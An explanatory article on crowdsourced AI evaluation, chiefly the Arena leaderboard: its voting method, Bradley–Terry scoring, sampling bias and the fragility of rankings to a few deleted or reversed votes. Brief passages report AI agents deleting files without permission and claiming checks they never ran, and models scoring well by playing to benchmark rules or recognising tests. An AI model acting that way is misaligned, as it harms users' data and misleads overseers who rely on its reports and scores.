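# Crowdsourced evaluation of AI: who judges, how representative they are, and how the results can be manipulated

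## What is crowdsourced evaluation of AI, and what forms does it take?

Crowdsourced evaluation of AI measures AI systems by collecting judgements from many members of the public. Participants may vote on answers, sit on a paid panel, try to make a system fail, or leave feedback as they work. The best-known example is Arena, a free website that ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023, and leading AI developers cite its rankings.

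On a typical visit, someone who needs a firm but polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler types the request (the prompt) into a box on the site. The site passes it to two language models, programs that produce text in reply to written instructions, and shows the visitor both letters. The visitor votes for the better one, and the site names the models only after the vote. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the same two models answer any follow-up requests until the visitor votes, and then the site draws new ones. Each comparison is called a battle, and any open website that works this way is called an arena, with a small a.

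Anyone may take part, as often as they like. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the visitor cast it while the models were anonymous. Anonymity is meant to stop people voting for a brand. Visitors can also pick two models by name, or chat with just one, but those modes don't affect the ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the method, also describes a filter that drops conversations containing names such as GPT or Anthropic, and "tie" and "both are bad" buttons for visitors who don't prefer either answer.

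A single vote provides very little information about a model. Arena's rulebook, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is ranked, and a statistical formula turns all the wins and losses into one score per model.

### Why evaluators turned to the public

The usual way to test a language model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, often multiple choice. Benchmarks are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them. But Chiang and colleagues pointed out that published test questions end up in the enormous amounts of text that developers train models on, so a model can score well because the answers were in its training data. Researchers call this contamination. Fixed questions also look little like the back-and-forth of real use, and many tasks, such as writing a letter to a landlord, have no single correct answer.

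The same paper sorts evaluations by two properties, whether the questions are fixed or fresh and whether the evaluator checks answers against a key or against human preference. A weekly programming contest supplies fresh questions with checkable answers. An arena combines fresh questions with human preference. This solves the two problems above, but without a key, the score measures what people liked, which may or may not be correct.

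The Berkeley team first tried replacing the answer key with GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. It used GPT-4 to grade answers when it released Vicuna, its own open chatbot. According to Arena, the team moved to public votes because the GPT-4 method offered no scalable way to keep ratings up to date as new models arrived. It asked voters to compare two answers, which requires no shared scale, instead of giving marks out of ten. As Chiang and colleagues explained, it is hard to hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard.

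This gives some protection against leaked questions, since there is no answer sheet to memorise, but the protection is only partial. Arena has put the share of fresh prompts at around 70% each month and concluded that the prompts a model will face can't be predicted. That goes too far, because some 30% of prompts are not fresh, and a developer can learn what sort of thing visitors ask, and what sort of answer they like, without knowing the exact wording.

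A newer argument is that a fixed benchmark stops working once a model recognises it as a test. Arena made this argument in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report added that developers had found their own models earning high scores by playing to a benchmark's rules, without having the ability those scores suggested. A stranger's request about a boiler is harder to recognise as a test because the stranger mostly isn't testing the model.

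### Arena's growth

*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the post that launched the site, published a first ranking based on one week of votes (24 April to 1 May 2023). The team's own model, Vicuna, ranked first. By January 2024 the site had collected 243,329 votes from 90,051 users on about 50 models.

The arena was more unusual for its number of voters than for its number of votes. Chiang and colleagues compared their data with a collection of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic, which contained more conversations (338,704) but came from only 143 people. That is nearly 2,400 conversations per person, against fewer than three votes per person on the arena.

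By April 2025 the site had evaluated more than 400 models, and Arena counted over 300 evaluations of models before their release. That month the founders turned the project into a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., as SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) reported. The site had already changed its name from Chatbot Arena to LMArena, and it shortened the name to Arena in 2026. By then, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*, it had expanded beyond language models to things like images and video.

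Most of the votes are recent. Chowdhry (2025), in *LMArena*, reported a total of just over 3 million in May 2025. In January 2026 Arena reported 50 million more since then. The latest full set of counts is from late June 2026. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos, the company's chief executive, reported more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month. IT之家 reported that by October the company was claiming tens of millions of monthly visitors.

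The site has collected 82 million votes from 700 million conversations, or less than one vote for every eight conversations, so most use of the site produces no judgement. Many visitors presumably come for the free models. The vote total doesn't separate votes in anonymous battles from votes between named models, which don't affect the ranking. Neither figure measures how many different people voted.

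Arena no longer relies only on human votes for its scores. In July 2026 it introduced AutoEval, which automatically estimates a new model's rating while votes are still coming in. Arena said this lets it rank a new model in hours instead of days.

### Other ways of asking the public

Open voting is one of several forms of crowdsourced evaluation, and their differences affect what the results mean. The table shows the usual pattern for each form, though individual projects combine them.

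| Form | Who may join | Who writes the prompts | What participants do | What they receive | How the evaluator combines answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open voting | Anyone who visits | The participant | Pick the better of two anonymous answers | Free use of the models | A statistical model turns wins and losses into a ranking |
| Recruited panel | People the evaluator selects, often to fill demographic quotas | Usually the evaluator | Rate or compare answers under set instructions | Usually a payment | Averages, sometimes reweighted so that each group has its share of the population |
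| Public input on values | Anyone, or an invited group | The organiser, sometimes with proposals from participants | Say how AI systems ought to behave | Often nothing, sometimes a fee | Tallies of support, or a written set of recommendations |
| Public red-teaming contest | Anyone who accepts the rules | The participant | Try to make a model break a stated rule | Prizes, points or recognition | Judges confirm each failure and count them |
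| Feedback during ordinary use | Users of a product | The participant, for their own purposes | Click approval, choose a suggestion, or correct a mistake | The product itself, sometimes free | Rates of approval or success for each model |

A recruited panel gives the evaluator control. The evaluator knows who answered, can show everyone the same material, and can have several people judge the same answer. But panels cost money, which keeps them small, and they are less realistic, because panellists may be judging answers to requests they would never make themselves, such as for help with a letter to a landlord.

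Public input on values differs from the other forms because it produces a standard rather than a score for a system. The standard might be a view on whether a chatbot should take sides in a political argument, and somebody then has to turn it into a test or a training rule. It is fair to ask of any consultation whether anybody does. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) proposed an index that rates AI developers on how far affected people can shape their systems. The index gives credit only where there is a public record of what became of the input, so a general feedback form without one earns no credit. For a consultation, the developer has to publish the submissions in aggregate, along with a decision and a reason for each proposal.

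In a red-teaming contest, people attack a model on purpose, for example by trying to get dangerous instructions out of it. Under Mushkani's index, such exercises should have a published scope and method, and a report naming the changes that followed or the risks the developer chose to accept. The scope matters for interpreting the result, because the number of failures found depends partly on how many skilled people were looking and for how long. Fifty confirmed failures therefore don't show how often an ordinary user would run into one.

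Feedback during ordinary use comes closest to real work. Simon Willison described one version, Copilot Arena, which the Chatbot Arena team announced in November 2024. Programmers installed an extension in their code editor and got free access to models in exchange for their votes and a log of their usage. Arena's Alignment Index, from October 2026, also uses people's real tasks. It compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which models worked as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks for users. Arena reported models deleting files without permission and claiming checks they had never performed. Finding such behavior this way doesn't require writing a test question, but a person or program still has to notice it.

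The table doesn't show who controls each evaluation. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 projects that gave people outside the development team some part in an AI system. It draws on an older distinction in evaluation research between participation as data collection and shared control over an evaluation's questions, interpretation and use. Arena's voters choose the prompts and the winners, while the company decides which models enter, how votes become scores and what to publish. That looks like data collection, and Mushkani's map excludes user testing that gives people no influence over decisions. Arena would probably object, since it tells visitors that their votes on unreleased models help decide which ones go forward, and it credits community feedback for many changes to its method. However, developers can consult the votes and still ignore them.

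### Samples, errors and what a score measures

All these methods use some people's judgements to learn about other people's. The target population is the group whose judgement the measurement should represent. For a company choosing a customer-service chatbot, that would be its customers. For a government worried about misinformation, it might be every adult in the country. Angelopoulos compared Arena to a democracy and wrote that "voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people", but this does not specify which people. Unlike an election, an arena has no register of voters, so its results reflect only the people who took part.

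Arena's voters are what statisticians call a self-selected sample, because they chose to take part. In Arena's early data, daily votes jumped whenever the site added new models or updated its ranking, which suggests that voters followed AI news, and 77% of conversations were in English. Sacra's investor report *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* compared Arena to Nielsen, the company that measures American television audiences. The comparison fits Arena's business better than its method, since Nielsen recruits the households whose viewing it measures.

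Collecting more votes reduces random error but not bias. Random error is chance variation, since a different thousand voters would have given a slightly different result. Bias is a lean in one direction that comes from who votes or how the evaluator asks, and more votes of the same kind leave it unchanged. Arena tells visitors that the more they vote, "the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes", which is broadly right about reliability but wrong about representativeness.

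Suppose programmers make up a third of the target population and prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, while everyone else prefers A 45% of the time. Across the whole population, A is preferred 50% of the time. If programmers cast two thirds of the votes, the expected result is 55% for A. With 1,000 votes, random error is about three percentage points either way, so the site might report anything from 52% to 58%. With 100,000 votes, the error shrinks to about a third of a point, so the site reports close to 55% even though the true figure is 50%. A small panel with the right mix of people could come closer. Evaluators can also partly correct the bias by reweighting the groups, if they know which voters are programmers.

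Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. An early case shows how it can fail on an arena. In a December 2023 update, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the research group then running the site reported a rating of 1201 for the March version of GPT-4 and only 1152 for the June version. That gap means the March version should beat the June version in about 57 battles out of 100. People may really have preferred the March version, but LMSYS offered two other explanations. The March version had left the site at the end of June, so the mix of visitors or their prompts might have changed since then, or the comparison might be unfair because the March version had never faced the newer competitors. To find out, LMSYS brought the March version back and started collecting new votes.

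Another check on reliability is whether different judges agree about the same answers. This can't be checked from Arena votes alone, because each battle normally has one judge, the person who wrote the prompt. Chiang and colleagues therefore compared crowd votes with those of expert raters and found good agreement. This is evidence that the votes were not noise, but weaker evidence that they measured quality, since experts and visitors can share a taste for confident, well-organised answers.

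That last worry is about construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. A perfectly reliable score can lack it, just as a bathroom scale with consistent readings doesn't measure height. People read an arena's ranking as a list of the best models, but each vote records only which of two answers one visitor preferred. In July 2026 Arena called factuality one of the most persistent questions users face, and launched a leaderboard based on both factual accuracy and preference. It would have had little reason to do so if visitors reliably preferred accurate answers.

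## How do thousands of votes become one score?

The simplest ranking would list models by the share of battles they win. But models on an arena don't all face the same opponents, so a mediocre model that met weak opponents could finish above a good model that met strong ones. Arena deals with this through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor one strength score and predicts a battle from the difference between two scores. If models A and B have strengths θ_A and θ_B, the probability that a voter prefers A's answer is

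$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

where e is about 2.718. Equal strengths give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.

### Fitting the scores

Nobody can observe a model's strength directly, so Arena's software estimates it from the votes. It uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the actual votes as probable as possible. This is easy with two models. If A won 58 of 100 battles, the best scores are those for which the formula gives A a 58% chance of winning.

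With more models, one set of scores has to fit many results at once. Suppose A beat B in 60 battles out of 100, and B beat C in 60 out of 100. From those results alone, the formula predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time. Now suppose A and C also met 100 times and A won only 60. No set of scores reproduces all three results. The best fit predicts that A would beat B 57% of the time, B would beat C 57% of the time, and A would beat C 63% of the time.

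Those compromise figures give A 120 predicted wins in its 200 battles, exactly the number it won. Predicted and actual wins also match for B and C, and they match for any number of models if every pair meets equally often and every vote has the same weight. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this property back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

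Because the site fits all the scores together, it can use shared opponents to compare models that have rarely been matched against each other. This matters because 300 models form 44,850 pairs. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical pair on Arena has only tens to hundreds of votes, while a typical model has thousands to tens of thousands.

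### Reading the scale

Arena's scores look like chess ratings because the site first used Elo, the chess rating system. Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits players who improve or decline. The Bradley–Terry model counts old and new votes equally, which suits a fixed version of an AI model. LMSYS switched because the newer method gave better statistical estimates, but it kept the chess scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For a win rate p, the gap in points is

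$$\text{gap} = 400 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Hays and colleagues reported in March 2026 that Arena's first-placed model had a 58% win rate against the model in twentieth place. The odds are 0.58 to 0.42, or about 1.38 to 1, which corresponds to a score gap of about 56 points.

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The site set it by fixing one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). A score of 1,500 is therefore meaningful only when compared with another score on the same leaderboard.

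### How many votes it takes

The table shows how many direct battles it takes to tell a win rate from 50% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that level, the margin of error is about 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of votes.

| True win rate | Gap in points | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 3.5 | about 38,400 |
| 51% | 7 | about 9,600 |
| 52% | 14 | about 2,400 |
| 55% | 35 | about 380 |
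| 58% | 56 | about 150 |
| 64% | 100 | about 50 |

Halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the votes needed to distinguish them. These figures are minimums. With 9,600 votes, the margin of error is one percentage point, so a model with a true win rate of 51% would show a statistically significant lead only about half the time. Detecting that lead four times out of five would take about 19,600 votes.

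Scores near the top of the ranking are close together. If 56 points separate first place from twentieth, neighbours are about three points apart on average, a gap just outside the range covered by the table. A sample of 150 votes can distinguish first place from twentieth, but distinguishing first from second may take tens of thousands.

Arena therefore publishes a confidence interval around each score. If the site repeated the voting many times with similar voters and prompts, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that unlimited voting would produce. For a model with the minimum 1,000 votes, against evenly matched opponents whose scores are already well known, the interval would extend about 22 points above and below its score.

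There are two common ways to calculate a score's confidence interval. The bootstrap draws votes at random from the existing set, refits the scores, and repeats this many times to see how much the scores vary. The "sandwich" method calculates the interval directly and remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry formula is only roughly right. LMSYS preferred the sandwich method in its 2024 paper because it gave narrower intervals in large samples. The site used the bootstrap for some time, but in December 2025 the company, then called LMArena, released code that calculates the intervals directly.

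Since November 2025, Arena has used the intervals to give each model a "rank spread", the best and worst places it could plausibly hold. Suppose model A's interval runs from 1494 to 1506, B's from 1490 to 1500, and C's from 1476 to 1484. A and B overlap, so each has a rank spread of 1 to 2. C's interval is entirely below both, so its rank spread is 3 to 3. Arena still sorts the models by score and gives each a different place, so A appears first and B second even though Arena's rule treats them as tied.

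### Ties and uneven matchups

The formula doesn't allow for ties, so the site counts a tie as half a win for each model. It does this by entering every decisive vote twice and every tie as one win and one loss for each model, as Huang and colleagues describe. This treats two models that always tie the same as two that each win half their battles, although voters see a difference between the models only in the second case. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) instead estimated the chance of a tie separately, which fitted Arena's votes significantly better.

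A relative score also can't show whether either answer was good. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that voters' standards rise over time. If people became stricter with all models equally, they might press "both are bad" more often, but the gaps between scores could stay the same.

The site doesn't show every pair of models equally often. LMSYS deliberately matched models of similar strength, since those pairs need the most votes, and the mix of pairs changes as models are added and removed. To correct for this, LMSYS weighted each vote by one divided by the probability of drawing that pair. If the site was ten times as likely to show one pair as another, each vote on the rarer pair counted ten times as much. This estimates the scores that would result if the site showed all pairs equally often. LMArena's December 2025 code also includes reweighting, which the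 company said ensures fair treatment of models with fewer battles.

Reweighting matters because the Bradley–Terry formula only approximates how people vote. If it described voters perfectly, any reasonable mix of pairs would lead to the same scores with enough votes. Reweighting also adds noise, since a few votes on a rarely shown pair can carry a lot of weight.

### What the formula assumes

**The formula gives each model a single score for all prompts.** A model that is excellent at code and poor at Korean therefore gets a score somewhere in between, depending on how many visitors ask for each. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found that win rates in Arena's public data vary widely between languages and other groups of prompts. Separate leaderboards for each task help, but each has fewer votes and so wider confidence intervals.

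**The calculation assumes that votes are independent.** But one person may vote many times and bring the same tastes to each battle. Suppose everyone casts ten votes, and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. Then 9,600 votes contain about as much information about a win rate as 5,050 independent ones, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent is too narrow.

**The formula assumes that everyone judges on one common scale.** It allows voters to be inconsistent, but it treats their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of methods for training models on human preferences, describes two ways this assumption fails. First, people's preferences can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because a different quality decides each comparison. If each win is by 60 to 40, the best fit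 gives all three models the same score and predicts 50% for every battle. Second, voters can want different things. If half always prefer A and half always prefer B, the total is 50–50, the same as if everyone were indifferent. The review cites a proof that pairwise votes alone can't reveal how preferences are distributed among different kinds of voter, which would take rankings of three or more answers.

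### Why the other models matter

When voters want different things, the choice of competitors can change who wins. Suppose model A writes short answers, model B writes long and careful ones, and model C writes long and clumsy ones. Sixty voters like short answers best, but if they have to read a long one they want it to be careful. The other forty want long answers, even clumsy ones. Give each model one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it:

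| Voters | Their order | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A, B, C | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | B, C, A | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | | 120 | 140 | 40 |

B wins, even though 60 of the 100 voters prefer A to B. This method is called the Borda count, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda.

If each voter judges all three pairs and we fit Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, B again comes first, about 53 points ahead of A. That gap implies that B beats A 58% of the time, but it does so only 40% of the time. Collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't correct this. But if C leaves the arena, A moves into first place, 70 points ahead of B, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. B was ahead only because everyone prefers it to C, while 40 voters rank A below C.

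This follows from the property described earlier: when all pairs meet equally often, the fitted scores make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins against the same field, so the scores rank the models in the same order as their average win rates. A model's average win rate against all rivals is a form of the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the case of unlimited votes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a version for voters who differ in ways the data don't record, such as their income or what they were looking for in an answer.

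If voters all shared one scale, the Borda order would match the order of true strengths, and adding C wouldn't matter once there were enough votes. When they don't, the method favours models that most people find acceptable over models that some love and others dislike. Halpern and colleagues describe this as rewarding breadth of support, and they note the classic complaint that it helps bland answers. This may suit a company that wants one chatbot for all its customers, but it is less helpful to someone choosing a model for their own use. Other ways of combining votes, including rankings that keep different groups of voters separate, weight breadth of support differently.

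A model's rank can depend on which other models are in the arena. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, took 57,477 public Arena votes on 64 models and removed the most influential model along with all its battles, about 6% of the data. Twenty-eight of the remaining models changed rank, one of them by ten places, and five of the top ten places went to different models. Some of that movement may come from having fewer votes rather than from differences in taste. But models regularly leave arenas when developers retire them, and a developer can also add near-copies of its own models.

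### When a few votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete from a dataset to change its top model. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to check the result. In the same 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two was enough to make two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place.

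Both deleted votes were upsets, in which the second-placed version of GPT-4 lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these change the scores most because a vote's effect depends on how far the result is from the prediction. A loss is 50 percentage points from the prediction if the battle was even, and 95 points if the formula gave the loser a 95% chance of winning. Huang and colleagues also had an AI model, GPT-5.1, assess the two votes, and it judged both untypical of what users would prefer. The votes could still reflect the voters' real preferences.

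In May 2026, Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended this to adding and reversing votes as well as deleting them. They concluded that, across seven datasets, changing fewer than 1% of comparisons could substantially affect the top places, the overall order and the confidence intervals. The table shows how many changes it took to replace the top competitor in each of the two studies.

| Data | Comparisons | Deletions (Huang and colleagues) | Deletions (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
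|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The 1% claim is too broad for first place, since MT-Bench and the tennis data both needed more than 1% by every method. Adding votes was less effective than deleting them. Nine extra votes changed the leader in the human Arena data, but in three of the seven datasets, adding up to 5% more votes did not. All these counts are upper limits on the number of votes needed, because both searches use shortcuts and can miss a smaller set. For WebDev, for example, one study found a set of 179 deletions and the other found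 a set of 18.

Although first place was fragile, the overall order changed less than the summary suggests. Thirty well-chosen reversals in the human Arena data lowered Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, from 1 to about 0.985. With 64 models, about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order.

Basketball scores aren't a matter of taste, yet deleting 17 of almost 110,000 games changed which team ranked first. This kind of fragility appears wherever the leaders are nearly level, even without careless voters or subjective questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench held up better because experts judged carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also has only six models, and a smaller field is less likely to have two almost tied at the top.

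### Why this differs from sampling error

A confidence interval reflects random variation in which votes arrive, while these studies describe what happens when somebody deliberately picks the most damaging votes. Huang and colleagues compared the two directly. When they deleted a random 1% of the human Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. When they deleted a random 0.1%, it stayed the same in 97. In the other eight datasets they tested, deleting a random 1% never changed the leader.

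The two kinds of error also respond differently to more data. If there are only two models and A wins 51% of their battles, deleting 2% of the votes, all of them wins for A, makes the result a tie. Reversing 1% does the same, because each reversal takes a win from A and gives it to B. This is why several datasets in the table needed half as many reversals as deletions. Going from 10,000 votes to a million cuts the margin of error from one percentage point to a tenth of a point, which makes A's lead statistically certain. But deleting 2% of the votes, all wins for A, would still erase that lead, although 2% is now 20,000 votes instead of 200.

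Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, showed that removing a small fraction of the data can change the results of a wide range of statistical methods. This sensitivity depends on the size of the effect compared with the variation in the data, and collecting more data of the same kind changes neither. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the estimated effect on business profits from negative to positive, though the original estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

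Paying attention to confidence intervals helps only partly. Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter test, which required a lower-ranked model to overtake its neighbour by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes, on average, as simply overtaking it. In the human Arena data, 19 deletions were still enough to swap 22nd and 23rd place in this way.

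These findings show that small decisions, such as a rule for filtering out suspicious votes, can determine which model leads when scores are close. They also show how few votes someone would need to add or remove if they could choose which ones, though real attackers have to get their votes past the site's defences. They don't show that the published leader is the wrong one, or that next week's votes will probably replace it. Outsiders can run these checks only on old samples, because Arena publishes its scoring code but only a fraction of its votes.

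Broderick and colleagues suggest treating a result that fails this test as less likely to hold for a somewhat different population, rather than throwing it out. A three-point lead is therefore a poor reason to choose one model over another for a company whose customers differ from Arena's voters. A 100-point lead is much safer, because erasing it in a contest between two models would require deleting 28% of the votes.

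## Who takes part, and can the result speak for the public?

Each battle in an open arena samples both a person, who has particular tastes, and a prompt, which suits some models better than others. Arena's ranking would be a poor guide for a hospital choosing a model for medical work if voters seldom asked about medicine, even if they were a perfect cross-section of adults. It would also be a poor guide to what doctors or patients prefer if most voters were computer science students, however many medical questions they asked.

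The people who take part also determine the prompts. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In Brazil, programming and technology made up a larger share of men's conversations than of women's, by somewhere between 3 and 11 percentage points. In Nigeria, women asked about health more than men did, although that gap was less certain after adjustment for the number of comparisons. An arena that attracts mostly men will probably collect more questions about code.

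### Arena's voters and their prompts

Arena publishes much more about its prompts than about its voters. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covered votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025. The prompts were in more than 100 languages, with slightly more than half in English. About 26% involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics. The company released 140,000 conversations with the analysis, but none of the main fields it lists records a voter's age, sex, job or country.

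Internet addresses give a rough idea of users' locations. *Search Arena* (2025), which describes a version of the arena for models that search the web, counted 11,650 users in 136 countries. The United States had the largest share (18.7%), followed by Russia (9.9%), Germany (5.9%) and China (5.5%). English accounted for 56.4% of prompts, so many people outside the United States must have written in English.

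Whether that is too much English depends on whom the ranking is meant to represent. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) compared the languages of 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, an early collection from the site, with estimates for all internet users. English made up 76.3% of the conversations but is the language of only 25.9% of internet users. Chinese made up 1.8% of the conversations, compared with 19.4% of users, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared in one conversation each. It concluded that the ranking reflects what "English-speaking early adopters prefer".

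That was a fair description of the early data, but ChatGPT's users are also a sensible comparison. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, over half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, so Arena's English share in mid-2025 was not far from ChatGPT's. The other languages match less well. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic lead among non-English languages on ChatGPT, while Russian and Chinese came next after English on Search Arena. This may be because American AI companies restrict their services in Russia and China, which makes a free site with many models more attractive there.

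A small share of voters also cast a large share of the votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analysed a log of 1.8 million battles from May 2023 to August 2024, with 491,867 voter identifiers. The busiest 1% of identifiers accounted for 22% of the votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. These identifiers come from network addresses, so people in an office may share one, and someone who votes on home wifi and on mobile data may have two.

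Scores can also be affected by how many times people vote in one session. In LMArena's 2025 data, about 30% of votes came from the second or a later round of a continuous session, and the longest session contained 118 votes. Including the later rounds lowered the scores of all Google's Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. This was partly because the site passed the winning answer to the next two models as context after each vote, and the Gemini models did better when that answer came from another Gemini model.

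*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that people first choose whether to use the site and then whether to vote. Most conversations end without a vote, so the second choice could matter a great deal. People might be more likely to vote when one answer is plainly bad, or when they are curious which models they talked to. The published totals don't show whether this is so. They also go out of date quickly, since Arena said in January 2026 that its community had grown more than 25-fold in a year.

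### Why a larger crowd can still be wrong

Statisticians have an exact formula for the error that self-selection causes. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived it for any average taken from part of a population:

$$\text{sample average} - \text{population average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

N is the number of people in the population and n the number who took part. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much people's answers vary, and equals 0.5 when the population splits evenly on a yes-or-no question. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between taking part and giving a particular answer. It is positive if people who would answer yes are more likely to take part, and negative if they are less likely.

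The formula is pure algebra, so it holds however people came to take part, provided that they answered truthfully. Random selection keeps ρ close to zero because it ignores what people think. Meng compares it to stirring soup well, after which a spoonful is enough to judge a pot of any size. When people select themselves, their opinions can influence who takes part, so ρ may not be close to zero.

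Suppose one million volunteers, out of 250 million adults, say which of two models they prefer. The population is split 50–50, and ρ, the correlation between volunteering and preferring the first model, is only 0.005. There are 249 non-volunteers for every volunteer, and the standard deviation of preferences is 0.5, so the error is 0.005 × √249 × 0.5, or about 0.039. The volunteers therefore favour the first model by about 54% to 46%. A random sample of about 160 people would typically be just as accurate, although the usual formula would give the million volunteers a margin of error of only a tenth of a percentage point.

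A very small difference in participation rates is enough to produce such a correlation. In this example, 43 out of every 10,000 people who prefer model A take part, compared with 37 out of every 10,000 who prefer model B. A mention on a podcast popular with A's fans might create that difference.

Adding volunteers would shrink the error if ρ stayed the same, but ρ usually changes as participation grows. If the site attracted ten million people instead, and A's supporters were still about 17% more likely to join than B's, the result would still be 54%, because ρ would have risen to about 0.016, cancelling the benefit of the extra volunteers.

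Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump in 2016 and being willing to tell pollsters one's choice. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

### What happened in the vaccine surveys

The accuracy of vaccination surveys is unusually easy to check because officials were counting the actual doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) took three online surveys' estimates of how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine and compared them with figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

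| Survey | Typical number of responses | How it found people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Emails and texts to households | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | A panel recruited by post from random addresses | 4.2 points |

At the end of May, the Facebook survey put the vaccination rate at 70%, while the CDC's figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021). Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the survey's 250,000 weekly responses were about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The smallest survey they studied had 95% confidence intervals that contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

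The Facebook survey invited active users at random, but those users chose whether to answer. People with no education beyond high school made up 39% of American adults but only 21% of the survey's sample, even after adjustment for age and sex. They were also less likely to have been vaccinated. Being small does not in itself make a survey accurate, since two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys in the study also missed the official figure.

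Nobody can run the same check on Arena, because there is no official count of which model people prefer. The correlation ρ is therefore unknown, and it may differ between pairs of models. If two models differ mainly in how well they handle Korean, people's preference between them may be unrelated to whether they follow AI news, and Arena's voters could be an excellent sample for that comparison. But if one model is noticeably better at code and the other at everyday advice, the voters' interests strongly affect the result.

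An arena ranking only needs to put the models in the right order. Because the same crowd judges every model, a bias that affects all models equally, such as general harshness, doesn't change that order. The order can still be wrong if the crowd likes one developer's style more than the public does. The vaccine surveys give another reason for caution about rankings. In March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking of the 50 states agreed only weakly with the CDC's (a Kendall's tau of 0.31), though agreement had improved to 0.78 by May. The comparison with arenas is imperfect because each state had different respondents.

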